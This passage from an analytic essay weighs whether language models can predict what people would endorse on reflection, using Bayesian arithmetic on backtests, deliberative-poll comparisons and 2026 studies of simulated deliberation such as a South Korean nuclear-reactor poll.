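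The comparison is less reliable than it looks. Hanson points out that differences between rich and poor people often don't match differences between rich and poor countries. For example, rich people save more than their poorer neighbors, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones. He even says that people with the values typical of rich countries are no richer, on average, than others in their own country, although Ghenis's figures show a clear gap on at least one question. Huemer observes that past aristocrats were wealthy and secure but typically not at all liberal. Ghenis accepts that the income gap doesn't show that money changes values, since education could explain some of it.

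Nobody can score the full conditional forecast, because no society has met all the conditions. A tester could check parts of it, for example by giving a model a country's values from before an unexpected economic boom, telling it how rich the country became, and asking it to predict the later values. Success would show that the model can predict how wealth, a social cause, changes values, but not that it can predict how reflection would change them.

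Ghenis also warns against treating predictions as prescriptions. Ghenis says forecasts should inform democratic debate, and would prohibit using them to override people's present preferences without a democratic mandate. Ghenis adds that choosing a forecast's conditions is itself a political act, because a forecast that assumes abundance and democratic deliberation will differ from one that assumes inequality and polarized media. The warning is right, but it limits what the proposal can achieve, because the conditions matter for AI alignment only if they improve people's judgments, and no forecast can establish that they do.

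### How much a success should count

Bayes' rule shows how far a successful forecast should change our minds. Suppose we think there is a 0.2 probability that a model can predict what people would endorse on reflection. A model with this skill would pass a particular test with probability 0.7. One that only follows trends would pass with probability 0.6, because opinion usually keeps moving the way it has been moving. If the model passes, then

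probability of the skill = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.14 / 0.62 = 0.23

Success has raised the probability of skill by only three points, because a model without the skill was nearly as likely to succeed. Even this increase is generous, because the 0.7 chance that a skilled model passes assumes that history moved toward reflection. If there is only an even chance that it did, and the skill gives no advantage if it didn't, a skilled model passes with probability 0.65, and success raises the probability of skill only from 0.20 to 0.21.

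Cases where the trend and reflection point in opposite directions are much more informative, provided the tester has an outcome that shows which way reflection went. A model that follows trends will usually fail these cases, so suppose it passes with probability 0.2. The table compares the results.

| Type of case | Pass rate with the skill | Pass rate without it | Probability of the skill after a pass | After a failure |
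|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and reflection agree | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| They point apart | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| They point apart, and the rival explanation is knowledge of social causes | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The last row shows why testing only for trend-following is not enough. A model might use party politics to predict that a trend will reverse, without any skill at predicting reflection. If such a model would pass half the time, a success is again only weak evidence of that skill.

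The type of case also determines how many the tester needs. A model with the skill will still fail 30 percent of the time, and each failure lowers the probability that it has the skill. Allowing for these failures, it would take about 64 independent cases in which trend and reflection lead to the same prediction to raise that probability from 0.2 to about 0.5. Two or three cases would typically be enough if the predictions differ and trend-following is the only rival explanation. The famous moral changes since 1800 include perhaps ten independent episodes, so the tester should look for cases of the second type.

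### Finding cases where trend and reflection point apart

A model that only extends trends will fail to predict a reversal in opinion. But a reversal doesn't test skill at predicting reflection unless there is independent reason to think that reflection favored the new direction. The fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations after 2021 is a poor test, because nothing suggests that people had thought harder about the question by 2024. A better test would be a case where people abandoned a view after learning that it depended on a factual mistake.

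Failed reforms can provide such cases. In 1930, support for compulsory sterilization was trending upward, although better information about heredity would have tended to reduce it. To pass, a model with a 1930 cutoff would have to predict growing support when asked for a forecast and declining support when given an idealizing prompt. The case is imperfect because some supporters would have favored sterilization for reasons unrelated to heredity.

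Deliberative polls provide a second outcome for testing forecasts, and they come closer to reflection than ordinary surveys do. Organizers survey a sample of the public, give the participants information about the issue, have them discuss it in small groups and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run over 150 of these polls. It uses four of the largest American ones, from 2019 to 2023, as a standard for judging how people's views change after they chat with a language model. The polls covered democratic reform, climate and energy, and relations between humans and AI. Relations between humans and AI are an especially useful subject here because there is little history for a model to extrapolate from.

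A tester could compare the results of a deliberative poll with later public opinion. Suppose 40 percent of the public support a proposal. After deliberating, 52 percent of a representative panel support it, but ten years later only 33 percent of the public do. A model should predict about 33 percent for later opinion and about 52 percent for the panel. If it predicts 33 percent for both, it may be a good forecaster, but it hasn't shown any skill at predicting the effects of deliberation.

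The model should make both predictions before either result exists. Organizers would also need a comparison group that answers the same questions twice without deliberating, because opinions can shift between two surveys anyway.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tried, with poor results, to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers had language models play participants, using the real survey respondents' records, and put them through a similar procedure in 83 groups of six. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favored resuming construction.

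| | At the start | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.2 |
| Simulated panel 1 | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| Simulated panel 2 | 69.5 | 45.0 |
| Simulated panel 3 | 43.2 | 49.1 |
| Simulated panel 4 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

All four simulated debates ended with a majority against the reactors, while most of the real participants who chose a side were in favor. The simulated participants didn't consistently end up closer to the real panel after debating than after each thinking alone. These results count against using today's models to simulate deliberation person by person. A model might still do better if asked directly how the whole panel's opinion would shift.

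Deliberation also differs from reflection. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzed three large deliberative polls and found that the support participants heard in their group strongly predicted how their own opinions changed. The effect was stronger when speakers justified their views well. This suggests that participants respond to reasons, but they may also be following the group. The effects on the spread of opinions also varied with context, so two polls on the same question might disagree.

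A few days of discussion is also far too little time for people to learn all the relevant facts and think them through. Most of these polls concern policies, and a person may change their mind about a reactor because they learned its price, without revising any moral view. The best topics for a moral backtest would be those where people already know most of the facts and disagree about what is right.

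### What a failure would show

A model could predict reflection very well and still predict history poorly. For example, it could not have predicted from the arguments against slavery the wars and parliamentary tactics that affected the timing of British abolition.

In the Bayesian example, the probability that a model can predict what people would endorse on reflection falls from 0.20 to 0.16 when it fails a test in which the trend matches those reflective views. GPT-4o's failure to forecast the recent fall in acceptance of same-sex relations is therefore only weak evidence about whether it could predict what Americans would endorse on reflection. Correctly forecasting a change caused by politics is likewise only weak evidence that a model has this skill.

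Failing to predict the result of a well-run deliberative poll would be more serious than failing to predict a decade of opinion change, because the poll gives people new information and time to think while excluding most of the other events that happen over a decade. A model that kept failing there could still be right about what people would conclude after years of thought, but its defenders would have no successful predictions to cite and no reason to trust its answers over anyone else's.
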